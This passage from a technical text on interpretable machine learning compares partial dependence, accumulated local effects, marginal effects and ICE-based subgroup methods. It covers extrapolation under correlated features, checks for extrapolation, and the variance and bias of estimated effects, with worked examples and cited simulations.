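Scholbeck and colleagues reply that the groups matter, not the structure of the tree, since two trees that look very different can produce the same groups. They recommend using methods that test whether a split is statistically significant and repeating the analysis on resampled data. The 500 samples in the wine study are a good example, although the first split of a tree is the easiest to find.

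Herbinger and colleagues tested deeper trees on simulated data in which the feature of interest interacts with five others. They ran REPID 30 times for each of four types of model. The first split used the same feature in all 120 runs, at almost the same value, but the lower splits varied more. With random forests, for example, REPID split one of the two second-level groups on one feature in 70% of runs and on another in 30%. Herbinger and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned different interactions in different runs. This is plausible, but it doesn't help an analyst who has only one trained model and wants to draw conclusions about the world, and who therefore has more reason to trust the first split than the later ones.

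Strong correlation between features can affect even the first split. Herbinger and colleagues simulated an outcome that rises with x₁ when x₃ is positive and falls otherwise. With a correlation of 0.9 between the two features, GADGET split on the wrong feature first in 30% of runs when it used the ICE curves of a neural network, but never when it used the slopes behind accumulated local effects. The earlier REPID paper proved that correlation between x and the other features adds no covariance term to R. This holds for any given prediction function, but the function itself may be unreliable at combinations of features missing from the training data.

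*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) nevertheless allows partial dependence for finding groups, though not for making predictions. It argues that a real interaction will make the curves differ even if the curves are biased. This difference may be enough to detect an interaction, but the 30% error rate suggests it isn't always enough to find the right split.

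### The path between two predictions

Averages hide differences between rows. Even for a single row, the difference between two predictions doesn't show how the prediction changes between the two feature values. A ten-year increase in age might add 5 percentage points to a patient's predicted risk, but we can't conclude that five years would add 2.5.

The non-linearity measure of Scholbeck and colleagues , also introduced there, tells us how far to trust this kind of interpolation. To write it out in full, let t run from 0 to 1 along the step, with p(t) = f(x + th, z) as the prediction on the way, s(t) = p(0) + t[p(1) − p(0)] as the secant and m as the average of p(t). The measure is

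1 − ∫₀¹ [p(t) − s(t)]² dt / ∫₀¹ [p(t) − m]² dt.

Like R² in regression, it is 1 for a perfect fit, 0 if the secant fits no better than a flat line at the average prediction, and negative if the secant fits worse than that line.

The next table applies the formula to simple paths. The last column shows the percentage of the total change that has happened halfway along the step. For a straight line, it would be 50%.

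| Prediction along the step | Non-linearity measure | Change after half the step |
|---|---|---|
| x² from 3 to 4 | 0.99 | 46% |
| x² from 0 to 1 | 0.63 | 25% |
| A single jump, 60% of the way along | 0.61 | 0% |
| x² from −0.211 to 0.789 | 0.00 | 7% |
| A single jump, 90% of the way along | −1.70 | 0% |

The second and third paths have almost the same value, although one is a gentle curve and the other is a sudden jump in a tree's prediction. A middling value is therefore not very informative about smaller steps. If a tree's prediction stays constant along the whole step, both integrals are zero and the measure is undefined.

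Scholbeck and colleagues treat values below 0 as clearly non-linear and values of at least 0.9 as nearly straight, a threshold they admit is debatable. For one wine with 10.7% alcohol, they tried many changes in alcohol content and marked those that reached 0.9. Within that range, a reader can safely scale the effect up or down.

The measure also works when several features change at once, but Löwe and colleagues note that it assumes they all change in proportion. If pH and alcohol both increase, it covers the path on which both reach the halfway point of their increases at the same time, but not a path on which alcohol increases first.

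Averaging the measure over rows brings back the original problem. The measure has no lower limit, so a few very negative values can dominate the average. In one simulation, Scholbeck and colleagues set negative values to zero before averaging, which prevents this but also hides how bad the worst cases are.

### One number or several

Scholbeck and colleagues argue against using a single number, such as the average marginal effect, to summarise a feature's effect in a non-linear model. They accept that such a summary would be desirable, but say it can't represent effects that vary widely. Löwe and colleagues call the danger aggregation bias, which means drawing false conclusions about individuals from results for a whole population. A winemaker who read that pH has no average effect might wrongly conclude that it doesn't matter for a wine with 13% alcohol.

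The average is still worth reporting because it is the expected effect of a given step in a given population, which the analyst can specify before training any model. A tree's groups depend on the sample, the model and the stopping rule. Another analysis of the same wines might find a threshold of 12% instead of 11.4%, and its effect for strong wines would then describe a different set of wines.

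Averages are also easier to compare between models and studies, as long as the step and the population are the same. Scholbeck and colleagues cite work by Mize and colleagues on testing whether marginal effects differ between models. Multiplying an average by the number of people gives a total. If a step adds 2 percentage points to the average predicted risk of 10,000 patients, the model predicts 200 more cases.

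Whether the average is the right number to use depends on the decision it is for. If every wine's pH had to rise by 0.3, the average would give the change in the mean predicted score, which is about zero. If the winemaker could choose which wines to change, the average would not help, because the model predicts that the increase would raise the scores of most of the weaker wines and lower those of most of the stronger ones.

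Scholbeck and colleagues are right that an average marginal effect shouldn't appear alone, but it is still worth reporting. The simplest addition is the standard deviation of the individual effects. For f = xz and a step of 1 in x, the average effect is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, while both are 0 for a model that ignores x. If the standard deviation is small compared with any effect that would matter in practice, the average is an adequate summary. If it is large, the analyst should look for groups with different effects and report each group's effect and size next to the overall average. Confidence intervals for the group effects need extra care when the analyst used the same data to find the groups.

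## Correlated features and predictions where there are no data

Partial dependence overwrites one column of the data, which can create rows unlike any in the dataset. Suppose a model uses height and weight, and the analyst plots the partial dependence on weight. At the lowest grid value, everybody is assigned a weight below 50 kg, including people who are two metres tall. The model returns a prediction for each of them, and these predictions count as much in the average as any others.

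Extrapolation is prediction at combinations of feature values for which the training data hold few or no examples. Grömping distinguishes two objections to it. Some combinations are impossible, such as a six-year-old who is 193 cm tall, and no prediction for them can be right. Others are possible but missing from the training data, so a correct answer exists but the model could not learn it from those data. Grömping considers the missing combinations a more important problem than the impossible ones. They are also harder to notice because they look plausible.

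Correlated features leave many combinations of values without data, and they are the norm in large observational datasets, according to *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, list correlated features among the difficulties standard explanation methods have with engineering models.

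### What a tree predicts for an empty region

Suppose we train a tree on four people to predict daily energy use.

| Person | Height (m) | Weight (kg) | Energy use (kcal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.55 | 50 | 1,800 |
| B | 1.60 | 55 | 1,800 |
| C | 1.85 | 85 | 2,600 |
| D | 2.00 | 95 | 2,600 |

A tree that splits at a height of 1.70 m predicts all four values perfectly, and so does a tree that splits at a weight of 70 kg. For someone who is 2 m tall and weighs 48 kg, the first tree predicts 2,600 and the second 1,800, and there is no basis in the data for choosing between them.

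The partial dependence on weight is flat at 2,200 for the tree that uses height. For the tree that uses weight, it jumps from 1,800 to 2,600. Both plots describe their models correctly, but neither is good evidence about the effect of weight on people.

A random forest's prediction for the tall, light person would be between 1,800 and 2,600, depending on how often its trees split on each feature. A linear regression extends its formula into the empty region, and its prediction is right if the formula is right. But Grömping points out that when features are strongly correlated, different regressions can fit the data almost equally well and still disagree where there are no data.

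### How far each summary moves a row

Marginal effects, differences in adjusted predictions and partial dependence all create new rows by moving existing ones, but the distances differ greatly. In Grömping's simulated data, x₁ has a mean of 10 and a variance of 4, and x₂ has a mean of 50 and a variance of 25. When their correlation is −0.9, rows with x₁ = 12 have an average x₂ of 45.5, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. The table shows how far each method would move a row with x₁ = 12 and x₂ = 45.5.

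| Calculation for x₂ | Furthest value visited | Distance from 45.5, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence on a grid from 35 to 65 | 65 | 8.9 |
| Difference in adjusted predictions between 45 and 55 | 55 | 4.4 |
| Forward marginal effect with a step of 2 | 47.5 | 0.9 |

Partial dependence combines every row with every grid value of x₂. Even if the grid followed the distribution of x₂, more than half of the resulting pairs would be outside the band that contains 95% of real rows at each value of x₁. An evenly spaced grid puts even more pairs outside the band because it includes extreme values as often as common ones.

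An analyst who uses a difference in adjusted predictions can limit extrapolation by avoiding extreme values. Forward marginal effects are usually the safest if the step is small, but Scholbeck and colleagues warn that they can extrapolate too. A single step may move a row at the edge of the data outside it. Switching a category can also be a large change, such as turning a January day into a July day while leaving the temperature at freezing.

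### Averaging over real rows

One way to avoid extrapolation is to leave the rows unchanged. The conditional-average curve is

M(a) = E[f(x, z) | x = a],

which we can estimate by averaging the predictions for rows whose x is close to a. Apley and Zhu (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, call this an M plot, short for "marginal plot", and note that some people use the longer name for partial dependence.

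As with the Airbnb listings, this curve mixes in the effects of correlated features. Suppose f = x₁ + x₂² and the two features are almost equal in every row. The conditional average for x₁ is then close to x₁ + x₁², even though f is linear in x₁. Statisticians call this problem omitted-variable bias, which also occurs when a regression leaves out a feature correlated with the one of interest.

Apley and Zhu's alternative, accumulated local effects (ALE), also stays near the real rows, but it averages changes in the prediction instead of the predictions themselves. To calculate an ALE curve:

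1. Divide the range of x into K intervals with boundaries u₀, u₁, …, u_K. Apley and Zhu use quantiles, so that each interval has about the same number of rows.
2. For each row in an interval, set x to the upper boundary and then to the lower boundary, leave z alone, and subtract the second prediction from the first.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right.
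5. Subtract a constant so that the curve has a mean of zero over the data.

In symbols, if interval k has n_k rows and a is in interval k(a), the estimate is

ALE(a) = Σ_{k=1}^{k(a)} (1/n_k) Σ_{i in interval k} [f(u_k, zᵢ) − f(u_{k−1}, zᵢ)] − constant.

For a smooth function and ever narrower intervals, this becomes

ALE(a) = ∫ E[∂f/∂x at (t, z) | x = t] dt − constant,

where t runs from the smallest value of x up to a. Partial dependence has the same integral without the condition x = t, so it averages the slope at t over all rows, while ALE uses only the rows near t.

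The subtraction in step 2 avoids the bias of the conditional average. For f = x₁ + x₂², each row has the same x₂² in both predictions, so it cancels and the ALE curve for x₁ is a straight line with a slope of 1. Like partial dependence, ALE therefore recovers the parts of any additive model, however strongly the features are correlated.

The three curves differ when the model has an interaction. We can calculate them for f = xz and the four rows (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). If the intervals end at 1, 2 and 3, the first contains two rows, whose differences of 0 and 1 average 0.5. The other two intervals have one row each, with differences of 2 and 3.

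| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| ALE before centring | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Conditional average | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

The ALE curve gets steeper because rows with a larger x also have a larger z. The conditional average rises further because it also includes the effect of the increase in z.

ALE also takes little computation. It needs two predictions per row regardless of the number of intervals, whereas the direct method for partial dependence needs 50 per row with 50 grid values. On Apley and Zhu's laptop, with a neural network and 100 grid values, a partial dependence plot took about 5 seconds for one feature and 8 minutes for a pair, while each ALE plot took less than a second. For tree models, fast exact algorithms for partial dependence have removed much of this advantage.

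ALE only works if the feature's values have an order, because it compares predictions at neighbouring values. An analyst who wants an ALE plot for blood group has to put the groups in some order first.

ALE can still extrapolate if its intervals are too wide. If the correlation in Grömping's data were 0.999, the standard deviation of x₂ among rows with the same x₁ would be only 0.22. With ten quantile intervals, the middle ones would be about 1.3 wide, so moving rows to the boundaries could take them well outside the data. Narrower intervals help, but they contain fewer rows and give noisier averages.

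### Three curves for a known model

Grömping's linear model with an interaction, which we met earlier, makes it possible to compare the three curves exactly:

f(x₁, x₂) = 200 + x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.1x₁x₂.

Its partial dependence on x₂ is 210 + 0.5x₂, whatever the correlation. The other two curves use the mean of x₁ among rows with a given x₂. When the correlation is −0.9, the covariance is −9 and this mean is

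10 − (9/25)(x₂ − 50) = 28 − 0.36x₂.

Substituting it for x₁ in the model gives a conditional average of 228 + 1.94x₂ − 0.036x₂². For ALE, we instead substitute it into the model's slope with respect to x₂, −0.5 + 0.1x₁, which gives 2.3 − 0.036x₂. Integrating this slope gives 2.3x₂ − 0.018x₂² plus a constant. We set the constant in the table so that ALE equals 235 at x₂ = 50.

| x₂ | Partial dependence | ALE | Conditional average |
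|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 230 | 228.2 | 248.0 |
| 50 | 235 | 235 | 235 |
| 60 | 240 | 238.2 | 214.8 |
| Slope at 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.66 |

Raising x₂ increases the prediction for an average row, but the conditional average falls because rows with a larger x₂ tend to have a smaller x₁, which lowers the prediction. At x₂ = 50, each unit of x₁ adds 1 + 0.1 × 50 = 6 to the prediction, and x₁ falls by 0.36 for each unit of x₂. The total slope is therefore 0.5 − 6 × 0.36 = −1.66.

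The bend in the ALE curve is harder to interpret because, for any fixed x₁, the model is a straight line in x₂. Rows near x₂ = 40 have an average x₁ of 13.6 and a slope of 0.86, while rows near x₂ = 60 have an average x₁ of 6.4 and a slope of 0.14. The ALE curve bends because it joins short pieces of these different lines. It rises by 10 between 40 and 60, but changing only x₂ from 40 to 60 would raise the prediction for a typical row at 40 by 17.2.

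If the features are uncorrelated, all three curves have a slope of 0.5 everywhere. When the correlation is +0.9, the ALE curve bends the other way. Its slope at x₂ = 50 is still 0.5, but the slope of the conditional average there is 2.66.

### Plots of trained models

Extrapolation did no harm in that example because we used the correct formula everywhere. Apley and Zhu give an example where it did harm with a trained model. They generated 200 rows close to the line x₂ = x₁, with an outcome of exactly x₁ + x₂², and trained a tree with 100 final groups. At x₁ = 0.2, the partial dependence was much too high because it included predictions for rows with a small x₁ and a large x₂, where there were no training data and the tree greatly overestimated the outcome. For small values of x₂, the partial dependence was too low because the tree underestimated the outcome for rows with a large x₁ and a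 small x₂, where there were also no training data. The ALE curves were close to the true line for x₁ and the true parabola for x₂.

Apley and Zhu then added noise to the outcome and trained a neural network on each of 50 new datasets. In cross-validation, the networks explained about 97% of the variation in the outcome, close to the maximum possible. The ALE curves were close to the true effects every time, but many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful. A model can therefore predict accurately in cross-validation and still produce a misleading partial dependence plot, because cross-validation tests the model only on rows like those in the data.

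These experiments compare the plots with the true function, so they combine errors in the model with errors in the summary. *Comparison of ALE and PDP* instead uses known formulas as the prediction functions, because with a random forest, a misleading plot could come from either the model or the plotting method. Partial dependence was correct in Apley and Zhu's example if we judge it against the tree's predictions rather than the true function. It accurately averaged those predictions, including the ones for combinations of feature values absent from the training data.

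Apley and Zhu's application to real data is less conclusive. They trained a neural network on 17,393 hours of bike rentals in Washington, D.C. The ALE curve for the "feels like" temperature rises up to about 26°C and then falls, while the partial dependence keeps rising even above 40°C. They prefer the ALE curve because it agrees with common sense. But common sense is about hot days, when the actual temperature rises too, and the model has a separate feature for actual temperature. We don't have strong intuitions about how rentals should change when the "feels like" temperature changes and the actual temperature doesn't.

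Grömping tested two random forests on 2,000 rows from the linear model with the interaction. One forest could choose either feature at each split, while the other could use only one feature picked at random. When the correlation was −0.9, both explained 95.3% of the variation in the training outcomes. Grömping also compared their predictions with the true function over an evenly spaced grid that included the corners with no data.

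| Mean squared error on the grid | Correlation −0.9 | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, correct formula | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| Linear model, no interaction | 29 | 28 | 30 |
| Forest, one random feature per split | 336 | 84 | 175 |
| Forest, both features at each split | 133 | 32 | 78 |

At a correlation of −0.9, one forest's squared error is 2.5 times the other's, although they fit the training data equally well. An analyst with only the training data could not have known which forest would extrapolate better.

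For the worse of these forests, the partial dependence on x₂ is almost flat, while the correct slope is 0.5. The ALE curve rises at roughly the correct rate in the middle of the range, then falls slightly towards the ends, where there are few rows. Most real rows are on a short rising part of their own ICE curve, and the curves fall elsewhere. At any value of x₂, only a minority of the curves are rising, so their average, the partial dependence, is nearly flat. ALE uses only the parts of the curves near real rows, and most of those parts rise.

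### Should ALE replace partial dependence?

Apley and Zhu recommend making ALE plots a standard part of machine-learning software. The case is strongest when the features are correlated, interactions are weak, and the model is flexible enough to predict badly where it has no data. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* reports a similar pattern for feature-importance scores. Scores built from local effects agreed closely with the usual scores when a model extrapolated reliably. When it extrapolated poorly, they agreed better than the usual scores did with reasonable definitions of true importance.

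Grömping nevertheless calls ALE plots defective, because part of an interaction enters the curve for a single feature when the features are correlated. Apley and Zhu give a clear example themselves. If f = x₁x₂ and both features are standard normal with correlation ρ, the partial dependence on x₁ is zero everywhere, but the ALE curve is

½ρ(x₁² − 1).

When ρ is 0.9, the ALE curve is U-shaped and rises from −0.45 at x₁ = 0 to 1.35 at x₁ = 2. The model's prediction is a straight line in x₁ for any fixed x₂, so the U is not the shape of the model's response. The conditional average, ρx₁², is twice as curved. Grömping argues that ALE has the same fault as the conditional average, but in the slopes instead of the predictions.

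Apley and Zhu reply that the U may be more informative than a flat line. When ρ is large and positive, rows with a positive x₁ mostly have a positive x₂, so a small increase in x₁ usually raises their predictions, while it usually lowers predictions for rows with a negative x₁. Apley and Zhu also say that the debate is largely academic, because nobody should interpret one feature's curve on its own when there is a strong interaction.

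ALE is better for finding out how small changes in x affect predictions for the rows that exist near each value of x. Partial dependence is better for finding out what the model would predict on average if everyone had the same value of x, but the result is useful only if the model's predictions for the resulting rows are credible. Neither curve is a forecast for one person whose x changes over the whole range. Apley and Zhu warn against reading ALE plots this way even for an additive model, because such a change would take the row far outside the data.

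ALE also can't show which of two correlated features matters in the world. In the energy example, the ALE curve for weight is flat for the tree that splits on height and jumps by 800 for the tree that splits on weight. The partial dependence curves differ in the same way. ALE avoids predictions in empty regions, but it still describes whichever model the training happened to produce.

Christoph Molnar's online book *Interpretable Machine Learning* has influenced this debate. Grömping quotes the 2019 edition as preferring ALE plots in most situations, because features are usually correlated to some extent. The book's current chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* advises caution with partial dependence when features are strongly correlated, because the averages then include unrealistic rows. This is reasonable, but analysts who switch to ALE need to be equally cautious about interactions.

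Drawing both the partial dependence and ALE curves is often best. If they agree, neither extrapolation nor the combination of correlation and interaction is likely to have changed the answer much. If they differ, we can't tell why from the plots alone. To help find the reason, Grömping suggests shuffling the x column to remove its correlation with the other features, then calculating ALE from the shuffled data. The result approximates partial dependence. The original and shuffled ALE curves use the same model and method, so any large difference between them comes from how x is paired with the other features.

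### Stratified partial dependence

Grömping proposes dividing the rows into groups by a feature correlated with x and averaging the ICE curves separately in each group. The plot shows each group's curve only over the values of x that occur in that group. A tall person's prediction then contributes to the curve for tall people, which does not extend down to 50 kg.

Grömping applied stratification to the worse forest by dividing the rows into quarters by x₁. The curves for x₂ rise in the upper three quarters and fall slightly in the lowest. In the true model, the average slope is positive in every quarter (about 0.25, 0.43, 0.57 and 0.75, from lowest to highest), so three of the four curves have the right direction. This is a clear improvement on the overall partial dependence, which was nearly flat, but stratification can't correct a forest that has learned the wrong slope.

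A second example uses 392 cars, whose engine displacement and horsepower have a correlation of 0.90. A random forest predicts fuel economy in miles per gallon, and Grömping divides the cars into fifths by horsepower. As displacement increases, predicted fuel economy falls most steeply among the least powerful cars. It hardly changes among the most powerful, except for a steeper fall at the lowest displacements, which Grömping warns the data hardly support.

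The method is harder to use when x is correlated with many features, because dividing the rows by all of them would leave very small groups. Grömping notes that one feature can sometimes stand in for several. For example, powerful cars tend to be heavier and have more cylinders, so grouping by horsepower partly groups by weight and number of cylinders too. These groups serve a different purpose from REPID's, which are meant to make the ICE curves similar. Grouping by a correlated feature can reduce extrapolation even when there is no interaction.

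### Detecting extrapolation

Extrapolation can make any of these summaries misleading, so checking for it before interpreting them is worthwhile. Suppose we train a forest on one feature, x, with values between −5 and 5 and an outcome of x². No tree has any splits beyond x = 5, so the forest's prediction stays constant there at just under 25, and nothing in its output indicates that it is extrapolating. The true value at x = 7 is 49. A forward marginal effect from x = 5 with a step of 2 is therefore zero, when it should be 24.

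The simplest check is whether a point lies inside the data envelope, the box formed by the smallest and largest training values of each feature. This catches x = 7 in this example, but it misses unusual combinations of ordinary values. Apley and Zhu's data lie near the line x₂ = x₁, so there are no rows near the point (0.2, 0.9), but the point is still inside the box.

The convex hull, which for two features is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the training points, is a stricter boundary and excludes (0.2, 0.9). But it can still contain large gaps. If the forest's training data had no x values between −2 and 2, x = 0 would be inside both the box and the hull, yet the forest would predict about 4 there when the true value is 0.

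Both checks can also reject ordinary rows when there are many features. With 1,000 training rows and 50 independent continuous features, a new row from the same population has about a 10% chance of falling outside the training range of at least one feature. The hull is inside the box, so the hull check rejects at least as many rows.

A density classifier estimates how common each combination is. The analyst labels the training rows "real", generates an equal number of artificial rows spread over the region of interest, and trains a classifier to tell them apart. If p is the density of the real rows at some point and q is the density of the artificial ones, the ideal classifier gives a probability of

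p / (p + q)

that a row there is real. Suppose the real rows for the x² forest are spread evenly from −5 to 5 and the artificial ones from −10 to 10. The real rows are then twice as dense inside the training range, so the probability is 2/3 there and zero outside. This method finds gaps as well as outer edges. For partial dependence, we can make the artificial rows by shuffling the x column, because the classifier then looks for the unusual combinations that partial dependence creates.

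The classifier is itself a trained model that can be wrong, and the analyst has to choose a cut-off below which a row counts as extrapolation. It helps to report the share of flagged rows at each grid value and to shade the parts of the curve where that share is high. Such checks also matter for security, because someone could manipulate a partial dependence plot by changing the model's predictions only in regions without data.

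Deleting the flagged rows and averaging the rest causes a new problem for partial dependence. Different rows would remain at different grid values, and Grömping points out that the curve would move towards the conditional average, with all its bias. Forward marginal effects are safer in this respect. Each effect compares two predictions for the same row, so deleting rows changes only the group that the average describes. The analyst should still report how many rows they deleted, because an average over the remaining rows may not apply to the deleted ones.

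For partial dependence, Grömping recommends plotting the ICE curves and marking each row's actual prediction with a point on its curve. If the points cluster on short sections of the curves, most of each curve is probably extrapolation.

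## How far an estimated effect can be trusted

A partial dependence curve can show a bank how its trained credit model treats age, even if the model is wrong about borrowers. But an economist who uses the same curve to estimate how borrowers' risk of default varies with age will get a wrong answer if the model is wrong about them.

Let f̂ be the trained model and f the true average outcome given the features. The bank wants the partial dependence or average marginal effect of f̂, while the economist wants the same summary of f. In *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023) treat the partial dependence curve of f̂ as an estimate of the curve of f. They point out that the curve of f may not exist when features are strongly correlated, because combinations of values that never occur have no average outcome.

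### Three sources of error

Suppose the economist could repeat the whole study many times with new data. The curves would differ from each other, and their average would probably differ from the true curve. Heiß and colleagues divide the expected squared error at any feature value into

squared bias + model variance + estimation variance.

Bias is the gap between the average of these curves and the true curve. It comes mainly from the model, for example from a penalty that makes its predictions too smooth. Model variance is the variation from retraining on new data. Estimation variance comes from averaging one model's predictions over a finite sample of rows, and is the main error affecting the bank.

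The model bias in partial dependence at x = a is the average of the model's bias over all rows with x set to a, so overestimates for some rows can cancel underestimates for others. These errors may not cancel if setting x to a puts many rows in regions without data, where the model can be wrong in the same direction for all of them.

The estimation variance of partial dependence at a is

(1/n) × variance of f̂(a, z) across the rows.

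If the heights of the ICE curves at feature value *a* have a standard deviation of 50, the standard error of their mean is 5 with 100 rows and 0.5 with 10,000.

For accumulated local effects (ALE), which add up average prediction differences within intervals of x, the main term is

Σₖ σₖ² / nₖ,

where σₖ² is the variance of the differences in interval k, nₖ is its number of rows, and the sum runs over the intervals up to a. This can be much larger. Suppose a model predicts z when x is above some threshold and 0 otherwise, and we have 1,000 rows in 100 equal intervals. Partial dependence estimates the jump by averaging z over all 1,000 rows. ALE uses only the 10 rows in the interval that contains the threshold, so its variance is 100 times as large.

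For a smooth function, ALE may need no more rows than partial dependence. For example, if f̂ = xz and 1,000 rows are spread evenly over 100 equal intervals of x from 0 to 1, each interval adds a hundredth of its own rows' average z. The total rise is the average z over all 1,000 rows, the same as for partial dependence. ALE therefore needs more rows mainly when predictions change abruptly, as they do in tree models. It also has two biases of its own, because intervals of finite width only approximate the curve and an interval without rows has no average to add.

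### Training data, held-out data or cross-validation

People who use these plots disagree about which rows to average over. Some prefer the training rows because there are more of them. Others prefer held-out rows because the model may have overfitted, or learned noise in its training data.

Heiß and colleagues tested both choices on three simulated relationships. In the simplest, the outcome is x₁ + x₂²/2 + x₁x₂ plus noise, and x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.9. The other two have independent features. One is a standard test function with a sine wave, a parabola and two straight lines, and the other is a physics formula for wave interference. All three include two features that have no effect on the outcome.

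They trained additive models, which add up smooth curves for single features and pairs, and XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees. Each came in a tuned version and a deliberately overfitted one. They used 1,250 or 10,000 rows and repeated every combination 30 times with new data. They computed the curves in three ways:

- **Training data:** train on all the rows and average over the same rows.
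- **Held-out data:** train on 80% of the rows and average over the other 20%.
- **Cross-validation:** divide the rows into five parts, train five models on four parts each, compute each model's curve on the part it did not use, and average the five curves.

The table gives the variances for x₂ in the simplest setting, with overfitted XGBoost and 1,250 rows.

| | Training data | Held-out data | Cross-validation |
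|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence, total variance | 0.226 | 0.242 | 0.129 |
| Estimation variance only | 0.0004 | 0.002 | 0.0004 |
| ALE, total variance | 0.101 | 0.602 | 0.099 |
| Estimation variance only | 0.076 | 0.428 | 0.088 |

We can judge the size of these numbers against the variance of the true curves. The true partial dependence, x₂²/2, has a variance of 0.5 over the data, and the true ALE curve, 0.95x₂², has a variance of 1.8.

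Almost all the variance in partial dependence comes from retraining the model. Even 250 held-out rows are enough to average over, and cross-validation helps because it averages five models. Most of the variance in ALE comes from the sample of rows. With 250 held-out rows and about 100 intervals, each interval has 2.5 rows on average, and about 8% of intervals have none. With all 1,250 rows, each interval has about 12 on average.

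The split between model and estimation variance is rough for ALE. Heiß and colleagues calculated model variance by subtracting estimation variance from total variance, which gives 0.174 for held-out data and 0.025 for training data. Training on 1,000 rows instead of 1,250 can hardly explain a sevenfold difference. In a few other ALE results, the estimation variance was larger than the total.

The experiments showed no systematic difference in bias between effects estimated from training data and from held-out data, although in theory only held-out rows guarantee that the average is unbiased for the trained model's partial dependence. For tuned XGBoost with 10,000 rows, for example, the bias in the partial dependence on x₁ was 0.414 with training data and 0.420 with held-out data. For ALE with 1,250 rows, training data often gave less bias, probably because fewer intervals were empty.

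Heiß and colleagues leave a fuller theory of this to future work. A likely reason is that neither summary uses the outcomes. Partial dependence also evaluates each row mostly at values of x other than its own, where a memorised outcome has less influence. Measures that compare predictions with outcomes, such as permutation importance, are more vulnerable to overfitting, because an overfitted model looks too accurate on its own training data.

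They conclude that training data are usually safe and that cross-validation is a good alternative, particularly for overfitted models. But cross-validation doesn't always have the lowest variance. For the ALE curve of x₁ in the same overfitted model, the variance was 0.152 with cross-validation and 0.101 with training data. A cross-validated curve also averages five models, none of which is the one the bank uses, so it suits the economist better. The experiments covered only two types of model and a few features, so the results may not hold for data with hundreds of columns.

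In these experiments, bias is a bigger concern than the choice of rows. Tuning XGBoost reduced the held-out variance of the partial dependence on x₂ from 0.242 to 0.016, but the squared bias stayed at about 0.15, or 91% of the remaining squared error. With 10,000 rows, the squared bias was still 0.12. The tuned additive model's squared bias was below 0.001 with either number of rows.

With 10,000 rows, tuned XGBoost's partial dependence curve for x₂ had a squared error of 0.123, compared with 0.005 for its ALE curve. Extrapolation probably explains the larger error, since x₁ and x₂ are strongly correlated. Unlike boosted trees, the additive model can extend its smooth curves into regions without data.

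### Intervals for one trained model

Confidence intervals differ in which of these errors they include.

| Method | Finite sample of rows | Retraining | Model bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta method | Usually not | Error in the coefficients | No |
| Fixed model | Yes | No | No |
| Refitting with a correction | Yes | Approximately | No |
| Bootstrap | Yes | Approximately | No |
| Debiased estimate | Yes | Yes | Corrects most of it |

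The delta method is standard for regressions. It treats an effect as a function of the estimated coefficients and approximates its variance by

J V Jᵀ,

where V is the covariance matrix of the coefficients and J lists the derivative of the effect with respect to each one. In a regression with terms b₁x, b₂z and b₃xz, the average slope is b₁ + b₃z̄, so its variance is

Var(b₁) + 2z̄ Cov(b₁, b₃) + z̄² Var(b₃).

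If the two variances are 0.04 and 0.01, the covariance is −0.015 and z̄ is 2, the estimated effect has a variance of 0.02 and a standard error of 0.14.

A random forest has no coefficients, so it has no V. A neural network has many coefficients, but the textbook formula for V doesn't apply because different sets of coefficients can give identical predictions and training usually stops before the fit is exact.

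Even when V exists, the interval can be too narrow. Molnar and colleagues fitted a correct linear model to simulated data with five features and used the variance of its coefficients to build 95% intervals for partial dependence. With either 200 or 1,000 rows, the intervals contained the true value only about 35% of the time. They left out the error from averaging over a finite sample, which was large compared with the error in the coefficients.

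This result is about the height of the curve. In a linear model without interactions, the difference in height between two points on the curve is the coefficient times the horizontal distance between them, whichever rows we average over. So in that example, the delta method remains sound for the average marginal effect and for differences in adjusted predictions.

An interval that treats the model as fixed includes only the error that the delta method leaves out. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the rows' predictions divided by √n. For the three houses in the earlier example, the predictions at 90 square metres are 150, 150 and 200. Their mean is 166.7, with a standard error of 16.7. Using the t-distribution with two degrees of freedom, the 95% interval is 95 to 238.

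With enough rows, this interval shrinks to almost nothing, even if the model is useless. That is correct for the bank, which wants to know what the model does, but it would badly mislead the economist. For the difference between the curve's heights at two feature values, the analyst should first calculate the difference in predictions for each row, then use the standard deviation of those differences, because the errors in the two heights largely cancel.

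### Refitting the model

To include model variance, the analyst has to train more than one model. Molnar and colleagues draw m training sets from the data, train a model on each, calculate its curve on the rows left out, and average the m curves. If S² is the variance of the m heights at a feature value, the obvious variance for their average is S²/m. This would be right for m new datasets, but these training sets share many rows, so the models tend to make the same mistakes. Molnar and colleagues instead use

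(1/m + n₂/n₁) S²,

where n₁ is the number of training rows and n₂ the number left out. Nadeau and Bengio originally proposed this correction for estimates of prediction error. With 15 models and 63.2% of the rows in each training set, the factor rises from 0.067 to 0.649, which makes the intervals about three times as wide.

In simulations with linear models, trees and forests, uncorrected 95% intervals for partial dependence contained their target only 33% to 59% of the time, compared with 80% to 98% for corrected intervals. Training more models shrinks the 1/m term without adding information to the data, and Molnar and colleagues found that it made coverage worse. They recommend about 15 refits.

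Refitting a model can change a conclusion. A random forest trained on data from 918 patients predicts heart disease, and its conditional-average curve for age has a bump at around 50. Averaging 15 refitted forests smooths the bump and widens the band around the curve, so part of the bump was probably due to chance in one training run.

The target in the simulations was the average curve the algorithm would produce, which equals the true curve only if the algorithm is unbiased. Molnar and colleagues call the assumption of no bias critical and hard to test, and many algorithms are designed to allow some bias in order to reduce variance. In the experiment by Heiß and colleagues, the partial dependence of tuned XGBoost on x₂ had a typical bias of 0.39 and a standard deviation of 0.12. An interval of two standard deviations (0.24) on either side of the estimate would therefore miss the true curve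 over much of its range.

### Bootstrapped slopes and regression coefficients

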